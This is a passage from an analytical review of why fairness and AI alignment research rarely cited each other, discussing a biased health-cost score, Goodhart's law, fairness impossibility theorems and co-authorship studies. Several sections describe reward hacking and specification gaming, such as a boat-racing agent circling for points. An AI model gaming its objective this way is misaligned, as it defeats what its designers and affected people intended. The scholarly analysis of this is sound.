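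The reasoning behind such a verdict assumes that an employer wants to maximize profit. Let M be what a candidate would add to profits before wages, w the wage, X what the employer knows about the candidate, and m(X) the average of M among candidates with the same X. The employer makes the most profit by hiring everyone for whom m(X) > w. Suppose for simplicity that the employer knows only which group each candidate belongs to. If the people hired from one group turn out to be more productive than those hired from another, the employer could have made more money by hiring more of the first group and fewer of the second. A common test for discrimination checks for this difference in productivity, which predictive parity also rules out. On this reading, an employer is "unbiased" if it could not have made more money by hiring differently.

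Kasy would instead ask how a decision changes the lives of the people it affects, giving the most weight to the worst off. By that standard, the promotion algorithm looks bad no matter how accurate it is.

The argument is persuasive for predictive parity but less so for error-rate balance. Hardt and colleagues' imaginary lender lost about a fifth of its profit by enforcing error-rate balance, so that criterion hardly serves the lender. Kasy replies that the contradictions between fairness criteria, and between fairness and profit, vanish when profits are maximized. That can be true in general only if the employer knows exactly how productive each candidate would be. This is Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for perfect prediction, and real employers' predictions are far from perfect.

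How we interpret the impossibility theorem also depends on who we think the principal is. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024), like Mitchell and colleagues, links some criteria to decision-makers such as judges and others to the people they judge. On that reading, the theorem describes a conflict between principals, which no single designer can settle by thinking harder about what they want. But this explains only part of the conflict, because one person can want to satisfy both kinds of criteria.

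Some of Raghavan's suggestions change the decision itself. A court might use a high score to offer a defendant help, such as support in getting to hearings, rather than to justify detention. The criteria would still conflict, but people might mind the violations less, because a mistaken offer of help does less harm than a mistaken detention. An engineer who takes the court's objective as fixed would not consider this option.

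Much alignment research assumes that a principal has a legitimate goal and asks why the system departs from it, while many critics in fairness research assume that the system does what its owners want and ask who gave them the right to choose its goal. In a discussion at Harvard that Mert Geyiktepe wrote up, Kasy complained that talk of AI escaping human control distracts people from asking who defines its objective.

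The contrast is a matter of emphasis. Obermeyer and colleagues largely accepted the hospital's stated aim of helping patients with complex needs and showed that the target did not serve it, as an alignment researcher would have done. An alignment researcher who asks how to combine many people's preferences no longer assumes a single principal. The health score fits either account, because its buyers wanted both to help the sick and to save money.

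The table rates each finding by how closely its mechanism, and not just its vocabulary, matches the nearest idea in alignment.

| Fairness finding | Fault | Nearest alignment concept | Strength of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health cost understates Black patients' need | Mismatched target | Reward misspecification, with a proxy that is only correlated with the goal | Strong on how the fault arises, weaker on its effects, because the score does not act to raise costs |
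| Arrest records miss most crime, at rates that vary by place | Mismatched target | A reward based on a goal that the system can only partly observe | Strong, and in both cases nobody has the true outcome to check against |
| A higher cost cutoff widens the gap in need | Mismatch that selection makes worse | Regressional Goodhart | Moderate, because the error depends on group and the average need of those chosen still rises |
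| Asthma appears to protect pneumonia patients | Mismatched target that would also break down in use | Causal Goodhart | Strong |
| Teachers teach to the test | Breakdown under optimization | Adversarial Goodhart, reward hacking | Strong, although people do the gaming |
| Equal treatment rates without equal benefit, as in Weerts and colleagues' example | A fairness measure that fails as a constraint | Goodhart's law, read broadly | Moderate, because the measure was a rough proxy from the start |
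| Fairness constraints that make every group worse off, as in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* | An objective that leaves out patients' welfare | Optimizing an incomplete proxy | Moderate, because the harm comes from a fixed rule and does not grow without limit |
| Calibration and balanced errors cannot both hold | Conflict between goals | Arrow-style limits on combining preferences | Weak for misspecification and Goodhart's law, moderate for social choice |
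| A score serves an insurer at patients' expense | Conflict between principals | Social alignment, as opposed to direct alignment | Strong, but only if alignment covers people other than the system's operator |

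## Who connected the two literatures

Researchers began to connect fairness with alignment within two years of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But most gave the connection only a sentence or an example, and several misdescribed the fairness research they cited.

### Fairness as a neighbouring problem

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought a "fruitful intersection" between their five accident problems and related topics such as fairness was likely, but they did not say where it might be. Their introduction strongly supports work on fairness, privacy and security, then turns to accidents as "another class of problem". Near the end, they list six related topics, which are privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. The entry on fairness is one question, about how to make sure that machine learning systems do not discriminate, followed by six references.

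Amodei and colleagues count unintended harm from a badly chosen objective as an accident. Discrimination can be an accident in this sense. The health score is an example if the managers who bought it wanted to find the sickest patients.

In April 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that problems of fairness and bias in machine learning "are fundamentally alignment problems". They cited Kleinberg and colleagues as well as Hardt and colleagues. The paper mainly compares rewards with contracts. A buyer who promises $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday has probably not said what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts leave such gaps because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecification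 is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The point about verification fits the health score closely. A hospital cannot train a model to predict need if its records have no entry for need, just as an employer cannot pay for effort that nobody can check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not develop this parallel. They give fairness two sentences in a list of alignment problems, describing the technical literature as a search for ways to align decisions with complex human goals, such as choosing job applicants by ability and not by gender or race. That description suits Hardt and colleagues' thresholds but not Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which shows that some goals cannot be met by any technique.

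Obermeyer and Mullainathan reached a similar diagnosis from within the fairness literature in January 2019, nine months before the full study of the health score appeared. Their conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), traces the bias to "the algorithm's objective function itself" and not to the data or the prediction method. They distinguished this from a mismeasured label, because cost was measured well enough. The algorithm optimized cost appropriately from a company's point of view, but society also cares about health. They described the harm as an externality, the economist's term for an effect on people outside a transaction.

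Amodei and colleagues had used the same term when they wrote that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities. Both groups used economics to explain what a badly chosen objective does to other people, but Obermeyer and Mullainathan mention neither Goodhart's law nor AI alignment in their abstract.

### An argument from impossibility

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) made the link to the other fairness finding, the impossibility results. It argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a fixed objective that ranks every possible outcome. It relies mostly on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare.

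Making a small population of very happy people even happier, while adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, seems not to make the world worse. Sharing welfare equally among all of them, at a level slightly above the lowest, also seems no worse if enough people gain. But the result is a vast population with lives barely worth living, which most people would rank below the original one. These comparisons form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can include them all.

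Eckersley responds by making the objective uncertain. Suppose a system assigns probabilities to different rankings, and the cycle contains n comparisons. Every ranking must break at least one comparison, so the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With three comparisons, there is a principle that the system has at least a one in three chance of violating.

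Eckersley mentions fairness research in one sentence, saying that it is "already producing its own impossibility results" and citing Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues. He also lists criminal risk scores among the systems that face such conflicts, because they trade public safety against the harm that prison does to defendants and their families.

The fairness theorem gives the argument less support than this suggests. It shows that no score can meet certain conditions together, but a court could still rank the available scores consistently, for example by adding up the violations with a weight on each. Rejecting a fixed ranking also requires the claim that nobody can justify the weights. Eckersley does offer a reason of that kind, arguing that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system while people disagree so much about which ethical principle to give up. This reason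 applies to courts too, but an uncertain system is of limited use to them. Eckersley suggests that such a system might do nothing, choose at random or ask a person, and a court that does nothing about a detained defendant has in effect decided to keep detaining them.

### Goodhart's law and bias in the same paper

Three papers from February 2020 described biased algorithms in terms familiar from alignment research. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) treated fairness violations as value misalignment and argued that researchers should examine whole systems of people and software instead of single algorithms. *No computation without representation* (2020) attributed the health score's bias to a "mis-specified objective function". It proposed a more diverse design team, which might have noticed the problem before anyone used the score.

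Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, made the fullest connection of the three. They began with the history behind Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it, and in most cases the relationship broke down. Thomas and Uminsky pointed out that training a deep learning model means adjusting it to reduce a numerical loss, so a measure is the target by definition.

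They then summarised Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms and described reward hacking. The same paper discusses arrests as a measure of crime, pupils' test scores as a measure of teaching, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer's stroke model, which had partly learned to predict who goes to the doctor.

Thomas and Uminsky used the stroke model to show that people often cannot measure what matters most, and used other cases to illustrate gaming. One of these was in England, where hospitals in the 2000s had a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff, or made patients wait outside in ambulances. Official figures showed that 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been.

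One of their remedies was to use several metrics at once, because it is harder to game them all. A law firm, for instance, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria instead. This advice is harder to follow when the metrics are fairness criteria. A court that monitors both calibration and error rates will learn more about its tool than one that monitors either alone. But if the court requires the tool to be calibrated and to have equal error rates across groups, no imperfect tool can pass when the groups' base rates differ.

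Later in 2020, Christian's *The Alignment Problem* brought both fields to a general audience. Cathy O'Neil, whose own book described the New York and Washington teachers' scores, praised its survey of the fairness community. According to *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, the first part covers biased training data, COMPAS and Chouldechova's theorem, and the second covers reinforcement learning and how hard it is to specify a reward. The book's title presents these as one problem. In the summary, however, the fairness cases illustrate bad data and conflicting values, and misspecified objectives come later, in the discussion of systems that take actions.

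### How alignment researchers used the health score

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) had an even better opportunity to connect the two literatures in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, a chapter subtitled "from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety". They cite the reporting on COMPAS and the study of the health score as cases of "social value misalignment", but they attribute such cases to biased data or labelling, and place the health score among diagnostic tools that perform poorly for women and non-white people. The score was not a diagnostic tool, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

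Later in the chapter, Gabriel and Ghazavi explain reward hacking with a boat-racing game, in which a system trained to maximise points circled to collect them and never finished the race. The designers of the game-playing system and of the health score had made a similar mistake by choosing a number that was usually correlated with what they wanted. The chapter does not compare the two cases, and instead links the fields through the question of whose values count. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical work on alignment imagines one person and one system, whereas fairness researchers often ask for principles that the people affected would endorse.

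*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) discusses proxies and Goodhart's law prominently. Two of its authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper illustrates the gaming of proxies with people who bred cobras, students who take easy courses to raise their average grades, and the boat race. Its section on alignment includes fairness among the values that a system might learn but does not mention the health score.

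It appeared in alignment work two years later, when *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used it as an example of proxy gaming. However, the paper described recent health costs as one factor the algorithm used to assess risk. A reader could conclude that removing past costs from the inputs would solve the problem, but the model would still be predicting future cost.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) correctly stated that the model was trained to predict cost. However, it dated the system's deployment to 2019, which was the year of the study, although the hospital records went back to 2013. It classed the score as specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The score meets that definition, but the model didn't find a loophole or act to raise costs, so the case is better evidence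 that designers choose bad objectives than that AI systems exploit them. The review also notes that no known case of specification gaming has been catastrophic.

A survey from the same month, *AI Alignment* (2023), treated fairness as a topic on the boundary of alignment and called its definition "relatively clear compared to other human values". Each fairness criterion is clear as a formula, but Kleinberg and colleagues had shown seven years earlier that several of these criteria conflict.

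### Links from fairness and from teaching

In the fairness literature, Jacobs discussed Goodhart's law in 2021, Weerts and colleagues based a paper on it in 2022, and Wang and colleagues included it among their objections to predictive systems in 2023. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Lecture 9*, a 2022 lecture on ethics for people who build AI systems, defined alignment problems as conflicts between what we want and what we get, and trade-offs as conflicts between what we want and what others want. It placed proxies under alignment. This division closely matches the one between a misspecified target and a conflict over goals.

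Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested Amodei and colleagues' categories against real failures. They covered safe exploration, side effects and the difficulty of supervising a system, but not reward hacking, the problem most closely related to the health score. Their medical case was IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments. One Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept its developers from patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. When the lung cancer guidelines changed because of a new drug, based on a trial with only four lung cancer patients, Watson's recommendations did not change.

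Watson shows the risk of substituting convenient data for the data a designer needs, a different fault from choosing the wrong outcome to predict. Raji and Dobbe came closer to the health score's problem when they discussed side effects. They argued that a reward can benefit the company that builds a system while harming other people, and that the company may know this. They therefore objected to the assumption that designers mean well.

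By 2025 the connection had appeared in course material. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a course design, has a unit on "failures of specification". The unit explains that developers replace a goal such as patient health with a measurable proxy, links this to reward hacking as Amodei and colleagues described it, and covers the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses predictive policing as its example of a misspecified objective. A model that predicts where crime will occur is only a proxy for what the police are supposed to achieve, and sending more officers to the places it picks keeps those places looking dangerous in the data.

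Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats choosing a target and Goodhart's law as separate difficulties. Someone removing bias from a language model must decide, for instance, that its association between "receptionist" and "female" is a stereotype but that the one between "queen" and "female" is legitimate. Großmann calls this an instance of alignment's "normative specification problem", deciding what the target should be. Goodhart's law comes in later, as an obstacle to training a system once someone has chosen a target. Großmann also cites Eckersley, but attributes Eckersley's argument to theorems about social choice. Eckersley had set Arrow's theorem aside because its assumptions might not apply to AI systems.

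### Measuring the separation

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers on reward misspecification and papers on proxy targets cite each other, so the claim that researchers rarely connected the two rests on reading the literature. Two studies have measured the separation between the broader fields of AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which includes fairness.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45 percent had only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and 9 percent both. They classified authors the same way, based on their papers, and then looked at who had written with whom.

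They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. The overall figure is higher because a collaboration across fields counts against both of the separate figures but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which gives

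- 277/377 = 73.5 percent for safety,
- 214/314 = 68.2 percent for ethics, and
- 491/591 = 83.1 percent overall.

If the same people had chosen collaborators regardless of field, about half of the collaborations would still have been within one field. The method creates some of the large gap between 50 and 83 percent, because a joint paper both makes two people collaborators and helps determine the field of each, so co-authors tend to get the same label. The three percentages also fit together exactly if there are only two groups of authors, but 51 percent of the authors in the network had keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller therefore probably left these people out of the calculation or assigned each to one field.

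Their other main finding is that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and compared the results with those from networks in which they had randomly shuffled the field labels.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
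| Chains that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Cross-field pairs linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The abstract reports that 5 percent of papers account for over 85 percent of the bridging connections, although the detailed results are for authors, not papers. Either way, the figure is almost as high when the labels are assigned at random, so it mostly reflects how a few people in any such network have very many co-authors. The last row is better evidence of separation.

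Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citation because they considered it a clearer sign of active collaboration, though they acknowledged that ideas can spread without it. Their sample begins in 2020 and leaves out journals and preprints, so it contains neither "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" nor the published study of the health score. Their safety keywords included "Goodhart's law" and "reward hacking", so a fairness paper that discussed either could count as mixed. They did not report how many of the 609 mixed papers were of this kind.

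In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured what papers in each field are about. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts, and 2,182 were classed as safety research. Only 8 of these mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. About 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

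This result again depends partly on the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one field, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually have counted as ethics even if it treated the bias as a misspecified objective. Of the 254 papers in any field that focused on race, 3 described racial harm in the language of safety, a figure that depends less on how the fields were defined. But a search of titles and abstracts would miss a safety paper that used the health score as an example in its main text, as the two reviews of AI risk did in 2023.

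## Why the connection was seldom made

No study seems to have asked researchers in either field why they so rarely cited the other field's work on proxies. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from what they wrote, a few first-hand accounts and some counts of papers. Any explanation has to account for the few researchers who linked fairness with alignment as early as 2018, since they show that the link was not hard to see. It also has to account for the fact that alignment researchers who used fairness cases often misdescribed them.

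### Different words for the same fault

A fairness researcher would describe the fault in the health score as label bias, poor construct validity or a badly formulated problem, while an alignment researcher would call it a misspecified reward. If this difference in vocabulary explains why the connection was seldom made, a search for one field's terms should miss papers that use the other's.

Roytburg and Miller searched for safety papers with terms such as "objective misspecification" and "specification gaming", and for ethics papers with terms such as "algorithmic bias". Neither list contained "label bias", "proxy" or "construct validity". On a set of papers they had already sorted by hand, the keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers but only 80 percent of the ethics papers.

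Safety researchers may also have mistaken label bias for label noise, the more familiar problem of training data in which some labels are wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, including label noise. Most of that work is about how to train an accurate classifier despite the wrong labels.

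But the vocabularies overlapped more than this suggests. Obermeyer and Mullainathan blamed the health score's "objective function" in January 2019. Amodei had used the same term for the same kind of fault more than two years earlier, in an interview that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript*. He said that a system can do harm because its designer chose "the wrong objective function", and that a robot might need a "cheaper proxy" for people's approval, since it cannot ask them about everything it does. Passi and Barocas wrote about proxies throughout their study of a data science team. Different wording could keep researchers from finding a paper, but anyone who had read it would probably still see the resemblance.

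### Predictors and agents

Fairness researchers were mostly thinking about risk scores, while alignment researchers were thinking about agents. If this difference helped keep the fields separate, they should have become more connected once both began to study language models, which can produce scores or act as agents.

There is some sign of this in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and research groups. Algorithmic bias was among the most distinctive topics in the ethics papers, and reinforcement learning was among the most distinctive in the safety papers. The two sets have become more similar in meaning over the years, mainly because the safety papers have moved towards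 the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making scientific prose more uniform.

Amodei's own account only partly fits the explanation. He told his interviewer that he had become especially interested in reinforcement learning because more can go wrong when a system controls physical things directly. But he also talked about ordinary predictors, such as speech recognisers that work well for American speakers and badly for people with other accents. One of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", robustness to distributional shift, applies to any model used on data unlike its training data, so risk scores were well within the paper's scope.

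The difference better explains why fairness researchers seldom made the connection. A score that ranks patients does not exploit loopholes, so these researchers had little use for the idea of reward hacking. But they knew about teachers and clinics that game a measure, and Goodhart's law also covers that kind of gaming.

### Where each field looked for the cause

In the same interview, Amodei brought up a case of racial bias in which Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed it mainly to training data that contained too few people with dark skin, and used it as an example of distributional shift. He did not connect it to badly chosen objectives, which he had discussed a few minutes earlier.

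That was a reasonable diagnosis of the photo software. But alignment researchers later explained the health score in much the same way. In 2021, Gabriel and Ghazavi attributed cases like it to biased data or labelling. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treated past costs as an input to the score and overlooked that its target was future cost. Anyone who thinks of bias as a fault in the data has no reason to look for examples of bias when writing about misspecified objectives. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one also accounts for the misdescriptions.

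Many fairness researchers looked for the cause further back, in institutions and history. Raji and Dobbe discuss an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. News reports concentrated on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian away from a crossing. The official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how its drivers behaved but rarely did, and no change to the car's objective would have made them do so. Raji and Dobbe complain that work on AI safety too often concentrates on what the developer controls, such as the reward function. Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, made a similar complaint again in the title of *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

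Narayanan (2025) takes this line of thought furthest in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, which includes the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them. An algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to those people, so calling the algorithm itself fair or unfair applies the word to the wrong kind of thing.

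He gives an example from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. An auditor who tested only the score could not have found this.

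If Narayanan is right, choosing a better target is often not enough, and a fairness researcher who agrees with him has little reason to read about reward functions. Yet he also sees the need to state goals in advance as the "Achilles' heel" of algorithmic decision-making. He takes this point from Charles Lindblom, who argued in a 1959 paper on public administration that officials find out how much they value, say, speed against accuracy by choosing between actual policies, rather than by ranking their values first and then looking for a policy to match. Narayanan thus reached a version of the specification problem through work on public administration, without using Goodhart's law.

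Passi and Barocas watched something similar happen in a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The company wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and its staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the data scientists switched to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500. Many people had scores in a range that straddled 500, and the models sorted them little better than chance, so the company halted the project. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead.

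The goal had changed along with the proxy, and Passi and Barocas deny that the quality of a lead existed before anyone measured it. Most of the mathematics of Goodhart's law assumes that a true value does exist before measurement, and that the proxy equals that value plus an error. Readers who agree with Passi and Barocas may well find this formula unhelpful. In that case they would avoid the alignment literature because they disagree with it, even if they know it well.

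Another reason is that comparing groups appealed to a wide audience. Narayanan says that the fairness movement concentrated on these comparisons, and suggests it did so because computer scientists got clean mathematical problems, lawyers could apply existing discrimination law, and the public readily understood the complaint. As a result, sellers of hiring software could advertise that it had passed bias audits. As far as he knows, none of them has let independent auditors test whether the software predicts who will do a job well.

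Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count gives some support to this. Ethics papers most often discussed the risk of bias in automated decisions, followed by unsuitable fairness metrics, biased representations and biased data. None of these categories is specifically about the choice of target. If few fairness researchers were studying targets, few were in a position to notice what alignment researchers had written about objectives.

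### One product or every system

Obermeyer and colleagues could remedy the problem by changing the health score's target. Fairness researchers could also advise against using a tool at all. Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning suits some tasks better than others. IBM's Watson, for example, did better at working with genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded, than at advising on cancer treatment.

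Amodei told an interviewer that earlier research on how learning systems fail was scattered and often tied to particular applications. He and his co-authors hoped to draw "general lessons" from it. If the search for general methods kept the fields apart, alignment researchers would tend to pass over a study of a single product.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows how a literature search can leave out fairness research. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then dropped those that dealt with one narrow application and offered no broader insight. The search would probably have missed the health score study. If it hadn't, someone applying the second rule strictly might have dropped the study as a paper about hospitals. These rules were an ordinary way to make a large literature manageable, not an attempt to keep fairness out, since Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh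 were arguing for a broader idea of AI safety.

This explains the neglect of the health score better than the neglect of the impossibility theorem, which is as general as anything in alignment research. Fairness researchers also needed general methods when nobody had a better label to switch to, as with crime. One such method, Guerdan and colleagues' correction for known error rates, is not obviously tied to any single product.

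### Venues, funders and hostility

The two main AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, both began in 2018. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety, and researchers often discuss the latest safety work in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. People who publish in such different places will miss much of each other's work. Roytburg and Miller conclude from co-authorship data that the barriers between the two fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. But researchers may decline to write together because they disagree, and that would produce the same pattern of co-authorship.

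Separate conferences cannot explain how the gap began. In 2016, two years before either ethics conference existed, Amodei and colleagues cited six works on fairness but did not pursue the connection.

The effect of funding is harder to assess. Roytburg and Miller say that AI safety is heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement whose members often prioritize preventing human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think money may be one of the main causes of open conflict between the fields, but they did not measure its effect. No one seems to have shown that a funder's priorities affected what researchers read or cited.

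The hostility is well documented. Its main source is the argument that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. This distraction argument became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critical paper on language models.

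Four of that paper's authors objected. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* adds that the harms are "real and present" and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

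On the safety side, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who considers the prospect of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", though he wants urgent action on those as well. Häggström, a mathematician who works mainly on safety, writes that safety researchers almost never complain to him about ethicists' work. By his reading, calls for the other side to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists.

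He is hardly neutral, and people on the other side had complaints too. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* describes people in the AI industry who feared that "safety" would lose its meaning if it came to include bias and diversity.

Whether safety research takes attention from ethics is an empirical question. Häggström points out that interest in one field could draw interest away from the other, or it could increase the total for both. He cites two early studies. In one, several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose during the rest of 2023, after that spring's open letters on AI risk, though the study cannot show what would have happened without the letters. In the other, an experiment, people who had first learned about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems. Neither study is conclusive, but both weaken the claim that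 ethics must lose attention when safety gains it.

Evidence of this kind will not settle the dispute for anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, calls it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing it is wasted even if the spending takes nothing away from ethics. But if the danger is real, as Häggström argues, the spending may be justified despite a loss to ethics.

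The timing counts against hostility as an explanation for the missing link. In August 2016, Amodei said that he had met nobody who thought researchers should work on only one of AI's social effects. He named unintended behaviour and unfair treatment as separate things that everyone wanted to prevent, and said some of his colleagues were very interested in fairness. There was already some friction, as Conn had watched researchers at White House events that summer insist on discussing only short-term problems. By November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was joking that the two communities "despise each other". But the connection had been rare for years by then, and explicit links continued to appear after the quarrel of 2023.

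People who make the distraction argument object to predictions of catastrophe, but one can use Goodhart's law without believing those predictions. Jacobs, Weerts and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used the law in work on fairness. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the papers that directly discussed existential risk belonged to the smallest of eight groups, while misspecification had a larger group of its own. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that people who reject the predictions will also resist safety measures that do not depend on them.

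Some researchers reject the division of ethics and safety into two camps. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call it a false binary in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*. Emily Bender, one of the four authors who objected to the letter, calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical in a post reproduced on OODA Loop.

### Perhaps there was little to miss

A sceptic could say that researchers seldom connected the fields because the two problems are only partly alike. If so, we would expect people who knew both literatures to have linked them, but only where the mechanisms match.

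Some writers did make the connection, but Thomas and Uminsky used separate cases to illustrate mismeasurement and gaming, and Eckersley compared the fairness theorem with impossibility results in ethics, not with Goodhart's law. Sceptics who doubt that the theorem describes a specification problem are probably right, because correcting a misspecified objective does not remove the conflict between fairness criteria.

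The sceptic has a weaker case on the health score. The mistakes in later accounts of it suggest that alignment researchers had not looked closely enough to judge whether it was relevant. Both fields were also working on how to tell a system what people want. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the solutions that the two fields propose, the most striking overlap was in work on understanding human values and preferences and building them into AI systems. One person did all the sorting, from titles and abstracts, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

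### Older sources

Fairness and alignment researchers may also not have needed each other's work because both could learn from older fields, especially economics and psychometrics, the science of mental testing. If so, they would have reached similar conclusions separately while citing the same earlier work.

Both fields borrowed the idea of an externality from economics, but many of the sources that fairness researchers used were not shared. Jacobs and Wallach drew on psychometrics, and Narayanan on public administration. Passi and Barocas relied on the sociology of science and on early writing about data mining. They recount that data miners were discussing in 1996 how much of a project's effort can go into "properly formulating the problem". Later guides set out the steps for turning a business goal into something to predict.

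It is therefore easier to show that fairness and alignment researchers reached similar ideas independently than that they drew on a common source. Fairness researchers could explain a badly chosen target using several older literatures, none of which concerned AI agents. This explains why few borrowed from alignment, but it explains less well why so few mentioned it, because researchers often cite neighbouring work that they did not need. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when groups work side by side without engaging with each other, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them, but they do not count how often this has happened.

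### What the evidence can separate

The best-supported explanation is that alignment researchers regarded bias as a data problem. This fits Amodei's account from 2016, before the fields had separate conferences or a public quarrel, and it predicts the particular mistakes that later writers made about the health score. Alignment researchers' search for general methods probably contributed too. On the fairness side, the best-supported reasons are that researchers concentrated on comparing groups and already had older ideas about measurement to use. Hostility between the fields has the least support as an original cause, though it may since have discouraged some people from making the connection.

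The effects of vocabulary and venue are much harder to separate. People who publish in different venues come to use different words, which then make it harder for them to find each other's papers. Existing counts cannot separate the two effects because the papers were sorted into fields by keyword or venue.

The explanation that the two fields pictured different types of system is also hard to separate from the sceptic's argument that the parallel is only partial. A risk score does not act to raise its target, which is largely why the parallel is partial and also why the fields pictured different systems. An alignment researcher who ignored risk scores may have soundly judged that this difference mattered or may simply not have thought about them, and the published papers look the same in both cases.

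Citation counts could help show whether vocabulary is part of the reason the connection was seldom made. If alignment papers cite fairness work on proxy targets more often when that work mentions Goodhart's law, and the venues are the same, then the wording makes a difference. To learn whether researchers ignored the connection or considered and rejected it, someone would have to ask them.

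## What borrowing across the two fields has produced

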